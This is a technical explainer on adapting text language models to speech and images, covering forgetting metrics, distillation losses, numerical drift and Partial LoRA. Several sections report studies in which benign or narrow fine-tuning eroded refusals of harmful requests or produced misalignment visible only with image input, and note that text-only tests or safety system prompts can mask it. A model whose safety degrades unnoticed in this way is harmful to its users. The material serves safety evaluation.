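*No Audio, No Transcripts, No Problem* (Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to adapt a speech recogniser built on Llama-3.2-3B. Before adaptation, the recogniser got 6.85% of words wrong on recorded calls about healthcare. Adapting it on real transcripts lowered the error rate to 6.13%, and adapting it on invented telephone dialogues lowered it to 6.29%. Sentences taken directly from written documents raised it to 7.63%, although they covered the same terms as the dialogues.

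The style of the text therefore affected how well the model transcribed speech, even though every batch also included source recordings. The harm from written sentences appeared only in the healthcare test, which had just 488 utterances. Written sentences made almost no difference on banking calls and lowered errors on insurance, telecoms and retail calls.

Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025) found much less disruption in an earlier study, *Low-Resource Domain Adaptation for Speech LLMs via Text-Only Fine-Tuning*. They connected Whisper to Qwen2.5-7B and trained the combined system on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They then adapted it to online presentations, using either transcripts alone or transcripts with matching speech. The table shows the percentage of words transcribed incorrectly.

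| Adaptation | Audiobooks, clean | Audiobooks, harder | Presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73 | 6.52 | 27.59 |
| Text only | 4.36 | 6.55 | 16.22 |
| Speech and text | 9.71 | 12.47 | 12.99 |

Text-only training hardly affected the original audiobook task, while training on new speech more than doubled the errors on clean recordings. But Fang and colleagues trained cautiously on text, cutting the learning rate to a twentieth of its earlier value and regularly measuring the loss on paired speech and text to detect when the model started getting worse at speech. They also kept the connector fixed during text training but updated it during speech training. Their result shows that careful text training can leave speech performance largely intact, which is compatible with the failures the Idiap group describes.

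The improvement on presentations came partly from the model wrongly inserting fewer words. Insertions fell from 14.58% to 1.66%, while omitted words rose from 5.38% to 8.35%. Training on less than an hour of medical transcripts lowered errors on presentations almost as far, to 16.53%. The training text seems to have helped mainly by stopping the model from adding words, and less by teaching it the vocabulary of the new field.

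### Refusals after training on harmless questions

A chat model refuses some requests because its developers trained it to. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning on harmless material changes these refusals, and whether the effect differs between audio and text.

They used two models that accept speech, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, and trained each with LoRA on everyday factual questions with short answers. One version heard the recordings and another read transcripts of the same questions, with the same LoRA settings and the same number of steps. The audio encoder stayed frozen. They then played each model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench in synthetic speech, and a separate classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. For one subset of the training questions, the share of harmful answers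 was:

| Model | Before training | After training on text | After training on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 2.12% | 20.19% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 16.35% | 9.42% |

In Audio Flamingo 3, training on text made the model safer and training on audio made it less safe. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both made it less safe, text more so than audio. A developer therefore cannot assume that the same input channel is safer to train on in every model.

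Roh and colleagues attribute the contrast to the connectors. Audio Flamingo 3 has a two-layer connector that, they say, puts speech in a region far from the text on which the model learned to refuse. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output to the backbone more directly, so speech and text lie closer together. This explanation is plausible, but they compared only one model of each kind, and the two runs also used different LoRA ranks and learning rates that differed by a factor of five. The comparison between text and audio within each model is more reliable.

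All the test requests were spoken, so the experiment shows that training on text can change a model's answers to speech, but not how training on audio affected refusals of typed requests. Xiang and colleagues did test typed harmful requests, and their models still refused nearly all of them while failing many ordinary instructions. The weakest result was for Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA, whose refusals fell from 97% to 88%.

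Roh and colleagues also looked for the change inside the backbone. At each layer, they averaged the internal vectors at the last position of the prompt, once for requests the original model had refused and once for requests it had answered. They subtracted the second average from the first to get a *refusal direction*, then measured how far the fine-tuned models' vectors extended along it.

In Audio Flamingo 3, this value at layer 26 fell from about 186 to about 34 after training on audio but stayed close to its original level after training on text, which fits the observed behaviour. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell from about 310 to 37 after training on audio, or to 42 after training on text. The text-trained version gave more harmful answers even though its value was slightly higher, so the measure does not reliably rank models by how often they refuse.

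The direction is also based on very few examples of compliance. The original Audio Flamingo 3 answered 40 of the 520 requests, and Qwen2.5-Omni answered only one. With a single example, anything unusual about that request becomes part of the supposed refusal direction. All the harmful requests came from one speech synthesiser, so the results might differ for real voices.

### Harm that shows mainly when an image is present

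In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on 1,500 pictures of faces paired with questions and racially stereotyped answers. They then tested it on unrelated material with and without images, using 250 questions about everyday pictures and 150 text-only prompts. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and they kept the worst of three answers to each prompt.

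With a rank-128 LoRA, the average score was 41.19 on typed prompts and 70.71 on questions with pictures. At rank 8, it was 39.12 with pictures but only 1.19 on typed prompts, close to the level before training. A developer who tested the rank-8 model only on text would have found almost nothing wrong.

The paper also reports 39.12, with the same margin of error, for a run in which only 10% of the data was harmful, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake. The typed and pictured tests used different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Asking the model the same questions with and without a picture would show how much. Still, the gap appeared at every rank tested, so passing a typed safety test is weak evidence that a model is safe if it also accepts images.

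### Comparing the adapted model with the original

It is tempting to test a speech model by checking whether it answers spoken questions as well as typed ones. The models of Xiang and colleagues show how misleading this can be. For Llama-3.1-8B, their results were:

| Training | Typed | Spoken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 53.56 | 44.49 | 9.07 |
| LoRA | 71.43 | 49.10 | 22.33 |

The fully fine-tuned model is worse at both kinds of question, and its gap is smaller because its typed answers got worse. Detecting this decline requires a comparison with the original backbone, which scored 72.39.

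A model trained on a new type of input has to be compared with the exact weights from which that training began. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on text before adding speech, and they used that fine-tuned version as their baseline. Comparing their speech model with Google's own chat version of Gemma would have mixed the effect of speech with the effect of differences in text training.

### How equal accuracy can hide changed answers

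Benchmarks usually report the share of correct answers, and that share can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose the original and adapted models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly:

| | Adapted model right | Adapted model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 580 | 120 |
| Original wrong | 120 | 180 |

Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, but now gets 120 wrong that it used to get right and 120 right that it used to get wrong. The two versions give the same answer to at most 760 questions, and to fewer if they sometimes choose different wrong answers. If the newly wrong answers are all about medicine and the newly right ones all about sport, the change may matter a great deal to a hospital. Two models with 60% accuracy can differ in whether they are right on as many as 80% of the questions.

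Averages over several tests can also hide changes. In the study by Roh and colleagues, one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60.2% on a spoken version of BBH, compared with 59.5% before training, but its rate of harmful answers to AdvBench requests rose from 0.19% to 30.09%. Another model, Kimi-Audio, lost 5.3 points on BBH overall, but it lost 16.4 points on puzzles about who is lying and gained 2 points on questions about the order of adjectives.

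Comparing answers question by question also makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 70% to 68%. If the developer treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so the drop could easily be chance. But if the developer compares individual answers and finds that the model lost 40 correct answers and gained 20, the standard error is only about 0.8 points, and the loss is fairly clear.

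When models sample their answers, the adapted model's agreement with the original should be compared with how often the original agrees with itself. In the museum example, the original model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so two of its sampled answers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The adapted model's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so its answers agree with the original's 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56), a drop of 12 percentage points from the 68% baseline.

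### Measuring drift with KL divergence

The KL divergence detects shifts like this one without any random sampling. It also needs no correct answers, so a developer can use any typed prompts that were not in the training data. One way to measure it is:

1. Let the original model answer the prompts, and save its answers.
2. Run each prompt with its saved answer through both models, and record their probabilities for every next token of the answer.
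3. Calculate the KL divergence from the original's distribution to the adapted model's at each token.
4. Report the average and the largest values separately for each kind of prompt.

Both models have to process the same saved answer. If each wrote its own, the answers would soon diverge, and a difference in the models' probabilities could simply reflect the different preceding words.

The largest values matter because an important change can affect a single token. Suppose the original begins its refusal of a harmful request with "I" (as in "I can't help with that") with a probability of 0.95, and the adapted model gives "I" only 0.30 and "Sure" the other 0.70. If "Sure" had the remaining 0.05 in the original, the KL divergence at that token is

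0.95 × ln(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.70) = 0.96.

Once the answer has begun with "I", both models may continue the refusal in the same way. The average over a 200-token answer would then be 0.005, even though the adapted model now complies 70% of the time.

The original model's saved answers never include passages that only the adapted model would write. If the adapted model starts repeating itself after an unusual opening, comparing the models on those saved answers will not reveal the repetition. The developer should therefore also have the adapted model write its own answers and compare the two models' probabilities throughout them.

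A large KL divergence is not necessarily bad. A more formal tone can change the probability of many words without making an answer less accurate, and the jointly trained model of Peng and colleagues followed typed instructions slightly better than the original model. KL divergence and agreement show where behaviour has changed, but benchmarks or human readers are still needed to judge whether the change matters.

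### Choosing the prompts

The test prompts should go beyond the kinds of text the developer mixed into training, since replay may protect those best. The studies above suggest including mathematics, instructions about format, long answers and harmful requests. The test should also include prompts that mix input types, because Tan and colleagues' model did worst on spoken questions with written options, and Gulati and Raval's model looked almost unchanged until it received a picture.

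System prompts can also hide a change. Roh and colleagues gave the version of Qwen2.5-Omni that had answered 30.09% of requests harmfully an explicit instruction to refuse dangerous ones, and the rate fell to 0.58%. The instruction is a useful safeguard, but a developer who tested the model only with it in place would have concluded that training had hardly affected refusals, while users who ran the model without it would still get harmful answers at the higher rate.

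It is best to run these checks during training as well as at the end. Fang and colleagues measured the loss on speech while they trained on text, and a developer who trains on speech can measure KL divergence on text in the same way. In the fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, most of the loss had occurred by step 2,000, so the first check should come well before that. The original model's answers and probabilities don't change during training, so the developer can compute them once and reuse them for every check.

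## How a distillation loss can be satisfied by changing both sides

A developer can train a model to answer spoken questions by using its answers to the same questions in typed form as the target. This requires no new written answers, but the model's text behaviour may change even though it is the target. The loss measures only how far apart the two answers are, so if the same weights produce both, training can reduce the loss by changing the answer to the typed question as well as the answer to the spoken one.

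Wang and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 in their paper on BLSP-KD, and developers still use a model's answers to typed input to train its answers to spoken input. *CORD* (2026) describes a method that uses an audio model's own text pass as its "in-model teacher", and reports that this narrows the gap between audio and text performance by more than 40%. That figure alone doesn't show that the model kept its text abilities, because the gap can also narrow when answers to typed input get worse, as happened in the fully fine-tuned models of Xiang and colleagues.

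### The two losses in BLSP-KD

BLSP-KD starts from about 1.9 million recordings with transcripts. Before training, the backbone writes a continuation of each transcript. During training, the teacher pass receives the typed transcript x followed by the saved continuation y, and in the student pass the connector's vectors for the speech s replace the transcript. The response loss compares the two next-token distributions at every token of the continuation:

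L_response = −Σ_j Σ_v p(v | x, y_<j) ln q(v | s, y_<j).

Here j runs over the tokens of the continuation, v runs over the vocabulary, and y_<j is the continuation before token j. The teacher's distribution is p and the student's is q. The saved continuation only provides context for the two passes. The backbone recomputes the target, p, each time, so saving the continuation does not keep the target fixed.

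The input loss makes the same comparison while the transcript is still coming in. After the typed words "Is the museum", the backbone gives some probability to *open* as the next word, and it should give the same probability after the sound of those words:

L_input = −Σ_i Σ_v p(v | x_<i) ln q(v | s_<i).

This works only if each speech vector matches one token of the transcript, but most connectors produce vectors at a fixed rate. Wang and colleagues therefore use continuous integrate-and-fire. The connector gives each encoder vector a weight between 0 and 1, which estimates how much of a token that vector contains. It adds up the weights from left to right and starts a new token whenever the total reaches 1.

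Suppose four encoder vectors get weights of 0.2, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.4, and the transcript has two tokens. During training, the software rescales the weights to add up to two, which gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The first token then combines 0.4 of the first vector, 0.5 of the second and 0.1 of the third. The second token combines the remaining 0.2 of the third vector and 0.8 of the fourth. In use there is no transcript to count tokens from, so an extra loss during training pushes the unscaled weights to add up to the number of tokens. Here that loss is |1 − 2|/2 = 0.5.

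Wang and colleagues call both losses KL losses, but the formulas they print are cross-entropies. The difference doesn't affect training in six of their seven BLSP-KD versions, because the backbone stays frozen and p never changes. When training can change the backbone, it matters whether the software computes KL divergence or cross-entropy, and whether gradients flow through the teacher pass.

### A live teacher with gradients on both sides

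Suppose only two next words are possible. The model gives them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) after a typed question and (0.6, 0.4) after the same question spoken. The KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The developer wants the spoken answer to move to (0.9, 0.1), which would bring the divergence to zero. But it is also zero if both answers move to (0.75, 0.25), which leaves the typed answer 0.072 nats from where it began. It would even be zero if the model gave (0.5, 0.5) after every question, whatever the question was. The loss is the same for all these outcomes, so it contains no preference for the original typed answer.

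If gradients flow through both passes, training pushes on the typed answer directly. Let p and q now stand for the probabilities of the first word, typed and spoken, and let u and v be their log-odds, so that u = ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2.20 and v = ln(q/(1 − q)) = 0.41. The derivatives of the KL divergence are

- p(1 − p)(u − v) = 0.16 for the typed log-odds u
- q − p = −0.30 for the spoken log-odds v.

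Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the spoken log-odds and lowers the typed ones at about half the speed.

Cross-entropy behaves differently, because it also includes the teacher's entropy, a measure of the teacher's uncertainty. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) separates the two parts to study failures in training image models. In the two-word example it gives:

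| Probability of the first word | KL divergence | Teacher's entropy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed 0.9, spoken 0.6 (start) | 0.226 | 0.325 | 0.551 |
| Both 0.9 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Both 0.75 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Both 0.99 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

Minimising the loss that Wang and colleagues print would lead towards overconfidence. It would not lead to the compromise at 0.75, because the cross-entropy there is higher than at the starting point. With gradients on both sides, the loss's derivative with respect to the typed log-odds is −p(1 − p)v = −0.04, so gradient descent makes the typed answer more certain, and the loss keeps falling as both answers approach a probability of 1. If the spoken answer favoured the other word, v would be negative and training would pull the typed answer towards that word.

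Training both sides has led to constant output in practice, though in image models. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020) trains a network to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of the same picture. When gradients flowed through both sides, the network quickly reached the lowest possible loss by giving every picture the same vector. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1%, no better than chance. Blocking the gradient on one side raised accuracy to 67.7%.

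That network started from random weights and had no other objective. A pretrained backbone already gives different answers to different questions, so a compromise near the original answers seems more likely than a complete collapse.

Wang and colleagues say that an ordinary LoRA would lead to a "degenerate solution" with a low loss and altered text behaviour, but they do not test this. The only BLSP-KD version that trains the backbone uses Partial LoRA, and the appendix adds only translation scores for each language pair, none of them for an ordinary LoRA. Their argument shows that the loss permits such a solution, but not how far a real speech model would move towards it.

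### A live teacher with the gradient stopped

Developers usually block the gradient through the teacher pass, so backpropagation treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. KL divergence and cross-entropy then have the same gradient. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives this result for a model that distils from itself.

Stopping the gradient removes the direct push on the typed answer. But each update still changes the shared weights, and the next teacher pass uses those weights to compute a new target.

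The effect occurs in a model with a single weight vector w, where the log-odds of the first word are w · x. The input x is x_t for the typed question and x_s for the spoken one. As in the earlier single-layer example, both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.3. Each training step adds a multiple of x_s to w, so raising the spoken log-odds by 1 also raises the typed log-odds by 0.3.

The two log-odds start 1.79 apart. The target, which is the typed answer's log-odds, rises 0.3 times as fast as the spoken log-odds, so the spoken log-odds have to rise by 1.79/0.7 = 2.56 for the two to match. At that point both answers give the first word a probability of 0.95. The typed answer has become more certain than at the start, although no gradient passed through it.

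With a dot product of −0.3, the two answers would meet at 0.86. If x_t were longer, its dot product with x_s could exceed 1. The target would then move away faster than the student approached it, so the gap in log-odds would grow while both probabilities moved towards 1.

### A frozen copy as teacher

The developer can use the original model's typed answers as the target throughout training. The target then stays at 0.9, so neither a compromise nor a constant answer satisfies the loss. With LoRA, this doesn't require a second set of weights in memory, because the developer can switch the LoRA off during the teacher pass. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) uses the original backbone as a frozen teacher, but also trains on batches of text to limit forgetting.

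The extra text is needed because a frozen teacher only fixes the target for the spoken answer, and users will type their questions to the trained model, not to the frozen copy. In the one-vector example, the update that raises the spoken log-odds by 1.79 also raises the typed log-odds by 0.54. The spoken answer reaches its target of 0.9, so the loss is zero, but the trained model's typed answer drifts to 0.94.

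*X-OPD* (2026) closes this gap by adding a second comparison. It samples an answer from the student and measures the difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities at each token, once with the student receiving the speech and once with the text. The teacher receives the text both times. The text-to-text comparison penalises changes in the student's answers to text prompts, at least for prompts like those in the training data.

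Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading, Not Thinking* that models often answered a question worse when it was shown as an image of the text, mainly because most of them wrote much shorter answers and skipped the reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.56% of the GSM8K mathematics problems as text but only 30.71% as images. The researchers therefore had the model write out its reasoning for typed questions, then fine-tuned it to produce the same reasoning from images. The written answers stayed fixed, so they acted like a frozen teacher, but they supplied sampled words instead of whole distributions.

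This raised accuracy on images to at least the level of text, and Sun and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting. But Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the typed version of MMLU fell noticeably, from 78.44% to 72.20%, even though the method's target was the model's own text behaviour.

### An update that is off for text

The teacher pass in BLSP-KD contains no speech positions, so with Partial LoRA it uses only the original weights. The teacher therefore remains the original model throughout training, even though it shares weights with the student. Training can change only the model's response to speech input.

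Turning the LoRA off differs from using a frozen copy only in what happens after training. Users who type their questions then get the original model's answers, if the LoRA stays off for them too.

The table shows where the one-vector model ends up in each case, starting from 0.9 typed and 0.6 spoken and using small steps on the KL divergence. The last column is the KL divergence from the original typed answer to the final one.

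| Teacher | Spoken | Typed | Drift of typed answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, gradients on both sides | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.022 |
| Live, gradient stopped | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.022 |
| Frozen copy, update on for text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.011 |
| Original weights, update off for text | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The training loss reaches zero in all four cases. The amount of drift depends on the numbers in the example, and a different overlap between the vectors could make a frozen copy drift more than a live teacher. Only the zero drift in the last row holds for any overlap.

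### Evidence that live teachers cause collapse

The best evidence comes from a kind of self-distillation in which the teacher is the same text model as the student, but with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution to the problem. The student learns to do as well without that information. Developers can give the teacher the student's current weights, the original weights, or an *exponential moving average*, which blends a small fraction of the student's weights into the teacher's after each step.

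Zucchet and Linderman (2026) compared these options in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*. They trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions for 150 steps, giving the teacher a successful answer to the same question. In all runs, they blocked gradients through the teacher and used a divergence halfway between KL from teacher to student and KL from student to teacher.

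With the live student as teacher, entropy collapsed, meaning the model became nearly certain of each next word. When the teacher was a moving average that took in 5% of the student's weights at each step, entropy did not collapse and behaved much as it did with a frozen teacher. The chemistry runs used one random seed each, but Zucchet and Linderman found the same pattern with three seeds on GSM8K, using the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. There, runs with the live teacher collapsed at learning rates where runs with a frozen or slowly moving teacher did not.

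They explain the collapse as a loop. The teacher's extra information makes it more certain than the student, and the student becomes more certain by copying it. The next teacher has the student's weights, so it is more certain than the last one. Much the same happens in the stopped-gradient example above, where the typed answer rises from 0.9 to 0.95 as the spoken answer moves towards it. A live teacher could also set off this loop in a speech model, because a clean transcript is easier to interpret than a noisy recording, but their experiments involved only text.

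The direction of the KL divergence also affects the risk. Zucchet and Linderman prove that if training minimises KL from a fixed teacher to the student and reaches an optimum, the student's average entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence. A student that can't fully match its teacher is therefore less certain than the teacher on average. Reversing the direction usually lowered entropy, and in their self-distillation runs it caused a collapse even with the moving average. BLSP-KD uses the KL from teacher to student, which should work against overconfidence as long as no gradient flows through the teacher.

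### Whether a slowly moving teacher is safe

Several other studies also find a fully live teacher risky, but their findings on moving averages differ. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), training diverged when the student was its own teacher. Using the frozen original as the teacher was stable but gave weaker results, because it did not reflect what the student had learned. A moving average of the student did best. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also stabilises training with a moving average, or by mixing the current teacher with the initial one.

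By contrast, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that a moving-average teacher with the same 5% rate shortened a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers and reduced its performance more than a fixed teacher did. The paper attributes this to a similar loop of growing confidence.

When a teacher is updated with a 5% share of the student's weights at each step, its original weights make up less than half of it after 14 steps and less than 1% after 100. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) argues that drift can build up without limit in such a teacher, because it takes in part of every student update. The paper's best short-run results came from freezing the teacher and replacing it with the current student every 50 steps. A moving average with the same average weight age gave a mean entropy of 0.727, compared with 0.499 for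 the periodic copy. The less stable teacher was associated with higher entropy in this comparison, so drift doesn't always show up as overconfidence.

The closest parallel to speech is *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study that aimed to make chat models refuse harmful requests in languages such as Bengali as reliably as in English. The teacher pass receives the request in both languages, with an instruction to reason in English, and the student pass receives only the Bengali. As with a transcript and a recording, one model gets the same content in two forms, and its outputs on the form it handles better are used to train it on the other. Qin and colleagues found that a frozen teacher worked best, while a moving-average teacher at the 5% rate caused both safety and general ability to collapse.

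A moving teacher's main advantage is that it improves along with the student. This matters little to a developer adding speech, who mostly wants the typed answers to stay the same, and any drift in those answers would also change the distillation target. The developer therefore has little reason to let the teacher move unless the speech training is also meant to improve the model's knowledge or reasoning.

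### What the training logs show during a collapse

A divergence close to zero can mean that the student has matched a good teacher or that both have stopped responding to their inputs. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* distinguishes two forms of collapse in image models, both of which bring the KL divergence to zero. In one, a single output dominates for every picture and the teacher's entropy goes to zero. In the other, all outputs become equally likely and the entropy reaches its maximum.

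Entropy does not always reveal the problem either. In *dIon* (2026), a model for mass spectra, the teacher and student settled on one output distribution for every input, even though the teacher was a very slow moving average. The divergence between them fell to near zero while the entropy stayed moderate. The variance of the outputs across inputs also fell to near zero, which revealed the collapse. A speech developer could track this variance too, but it would not detect a drift in all the typed answers if they still varied from question to question.

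Once the distillation loss is close to zero, other parts of the training procedure can determine the weights. *Decoupled Knowledge with Ensemble Learning for Online Distillation* (Shao and Chen, 2023) describes image classifiers whose weights occasionally all collapsed to zero when the teacher was a moving average of the student. Shao and Chen attribute this to weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks all weights, which dominated training once the teacher and student had become too similar.

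Their explanation is incomplete because these networks also trained on correct labels. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 still has a cross-entropy of 2.3 on those labels, so the cross-entropy loss should have opposed the collapse.

### Rounding errors that move an exact copy

Even a student that matches its teacher perfectly can drift, because computers round numbers. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) started a student as an exact copy of a small teacher network and trained it for 300 steps with KL divergence as the only loss. The correct gradient is zero, so the student should never change. With the standard functions in the PyTorch software library, it changed in all 2,160 runs.

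The table shows how often the student's most likely output differed from the teacher's at the end of training, for a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which, unlike Adam, does not rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

| Number format | Adam, rate 0.0001 | Adam, rate 0.001 | Adam, rate 0.01 | SGD, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 0.8% | 6.4% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
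| 16-bit (FP16) | 6.2% | 36.7% | 97.4% | 1.5% |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 1.5% | 7.5% | 46.1% | 0.0% |

The error arises when the software subtracts the teacher's probabilities from the student's to get the gradient. It calculates and rounds the two sets of probabilities in slightly different ways, so a tiny difference remains even when the models are identical. In 32-bit numbers, the false gradient had a length of about 0.00000005. SGD takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so it barely changed the weights. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, which turns even a tiny gradient into a step of normal size.

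Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, 2026) found the same drift a month earlier in a small network trained on modular arithmetic. With BF16 numbers, a student that began as a perfect copy of its teacher moved away from it and lost accuracy. Both groups prevent this by working from the differences between the two models' logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Identical logits then give a gradient of exactly zero, so the student doesn't change.

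The rounding error probably has little effect in most speech training. Spoken and typed answers differ at the start, which produces a real gradient far larger than the error, and Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such tiny gaps between student and teacher are uncommon in large-scale training. A text-to-text comparison like the one in *X-OPD* is more vulnerable to the error because the student's typed answers start out identical to the teacher's. Used alone, this comparison could push the typed answers away from the original, but the much larger gradient from speech would normally outweigh the error. Neither group trained a language model in these tests.

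Rounding also affects how accurately a developer can measure small drift. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with two copies whose weights they had compressed to 8 bits, running all three models in FP16. PyTorch's standard function understated the average KL divergence by 19% for one copy and 4% for the other, and gave impossible negative values for 30% and 12% of the tokens. Their formula, which uses logits, matched the 64-bit reference on every token. Repairing the standard function did not help much because its input probabilities had already lost the necessary precision. A developer who expects only slight drift should therefore save the original model's logits instead of its rounded probabilities.

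## Applying the update only at speech or image positions

Partial LoRA adds its term BAx only at speech or image positions, whereas an ordinary LoRA adds it at every position. *InternLM-XComposer2* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for a model that takes images as input, and Wang and colleagues used it for speech four months later.

In Partial LoRA, an image position uses the backbone's own weights plus a learned correction. Dong and colleagues chose this as a compromise. They argue that putting image vectors through exactly the same weights as text ignores real differences between pictures and words, while treating the two as entirely separate means that a great deal of training is needed to bring them together.

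### The formula and the forward pass

Let the mask m_i be 1 if position i holds speech and 0 if it holds text. A matrix W that used to compute y_i = Wx_i now computes

y_i = Wx_i + m_i BAx_i.

The software can set the mask without a classifier because it placed the connector's vectors in the sequence. When a user speaks the museum question to a model like Voxtral, the mask is 1 at the 375 positions that hold sound and 0 in the system prompt, chat template and answer.

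Dong and colleagues apply the formula to every linear layer in the backbone's blocks, with a rank of 256. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, A and B together have 2.1 million weights, an eighth as many as W. This correction is much larger than the one in the earlier rank-16 example.

In pseudocode, a forward pass looks like this:

```
function linear(x, m, W, A, B):
    for each position i:
        y[i] = W x[i]
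        if m[i] = 1:
            y[i] = y[i] + B (A x[i])
    return y

function next_token_probabilities(sequence):
    h = one vector per position   # from the embedding table or the connector
    m = 1 at speech positions, 0 elsewhere
    for each layer:
        n = normalise(h)
        q = linear(n, m, W_q, A_q, B_q)
        k = linear(n, m, W_k, A_k, B_k)
        v = linear(n, m, W_v, A_v, B_v)
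        a = attention(q, k, v)    # position i reads positions 1 to i
        h = h + linear(a, m, W_o, A_o, B_o)
        h = h + feed_forward(normalise(h), m)
    return softmax(W_out normalise(h[last position]))
```

The feed-forward part calls the same `linear` function for each of its matrices. `normalise` rescales each vector to a standard size, using a few trained weights of its own. Every new token of the answer is text, so its mask is 0.

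During training, the mask also multiplies each position's term in the gradient by m_i, so A and B learn only from the speech positions, not from the template markers that spoken and typed prompts share.

### Why typed prompts get exactly the original output

Take any position with no speech at it or before it. At such a position, every layer produces the same vector as in the original model. The proof goes through the layers from the bottom:

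1. Before the first layer, the vector comes from the embedding table, which training has not changed.
2. Suppose the vectors entering a layer match the original at all such positions. The mask is 0 there, so the query, key and value are just the original matrices times the original vectors.
3. The position attends only to itself and earlier positions, none of which holds speech. It therefore reads original keys and values, and its attention output matches too.
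4. The output matrix and the feed-forward part also run with a mask of 0, so the vector leaving the layer matches the original. The next layer starts from the same situation.

After the last layer, the vectors match the original model's and the output matrix is unchanged, so the probabilities match too. This holds at every position in a fully typed prompt, which contains no speech, and in the answer, since each token the model adds is text. The KL divergence from the original model is therefore zero at every token for any typed prompt, regardless of how long training lasted or how large A and B became.

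A developer can check this by running some typed prompts through both models and comparing the logits. Any difference beyond rounding points to a mistake in the code, such as a wrong mask, or to a shared weight that has changed. (Rounding can differ slightly if the software groups its calculations differently, as it can between two runs of the original model.)

The result also covers the typed beginning of a mixed conversation. If someone types three questions and then speaks a fourth, the first three answers come from exactly the original distribution. The key-value cache for a system prompt at the start is the same for spoken and typed requests, so the software can compute it once and reuse it.

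Granite-speech switches off an ordinary LoRA when the prompt is fully typed, which gives the same guarantee as Partial LoRA for those prompts. When the prompt includes a recording, the ordinary LoRA acts on all the text in the prompt and on the answer, while Partial LoRA still uses the original weights at those positions.

### What else has to stay frozen

The proof assumes that training leaves every parameter used on a typed prompt unchanged, including the matrices W, their bias terms, the normalisation weights, the text embeddings and the output matrix. Training any of them alongside Partial LoRA breaks the guarantee, however small the learning rate.

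The encoder and connector run only when there is speech or an image to process. In the BLSP-KD version with Partial LoRA, Wang and colleagues also trained the speech encoder and connector, but typed prompts still don't use any of the changed weights.

Models that represent speech as discrete tokens need more care because they add new vocabulary. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) describes a safe way to extend the embedding table by training the new speech embeddings while keeping the original embedding weights frozen. The tokens in a typed prompt therefore keep the same embeddings as before.

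The model's text output can still change if the new tokens also get rows in the output matrix, because the softmax then divides the probability among more candidates. Suppose the original model gives *no* a probability of 0.8 and *yes* 0.2 after the typed museum question, and the new tokens now take 10% between them. The probabilities of *no* and *yes* fall to 0.72 and 0.18. Their ratio is still four to one, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.105. Blocking the new tokens whenever the model should write text restores the original probabilities exactly. Some backbones also use one matrix for both the embeddings and the output, so training the embeddings of existing tokens changes the output matrix too.

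### Models that use the mask but train the backbone too

Dong and colleagues met these conditions only in the first stage of training, when they kept the backbone, InternLM2-7B, fixed and trained the image encoder and Partial LoRA, mostly on captions and similar data. A fixed backbone would still be able to pick up tasks from examples in its prompt, so they judged the training by how well the model did this.

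They found that the model could understand images after this stage but couldn't use the information well. In the next stage, they trained the backbone together with the encoder and Partial LoRA on many question-answering and writing tasks. They limited the damage to the model's text abilities by training the backbone at a fifth of the general learning rate and by taking 10% of the data in the multi-task part of this stage from the text used to fine-tune InternLM2.

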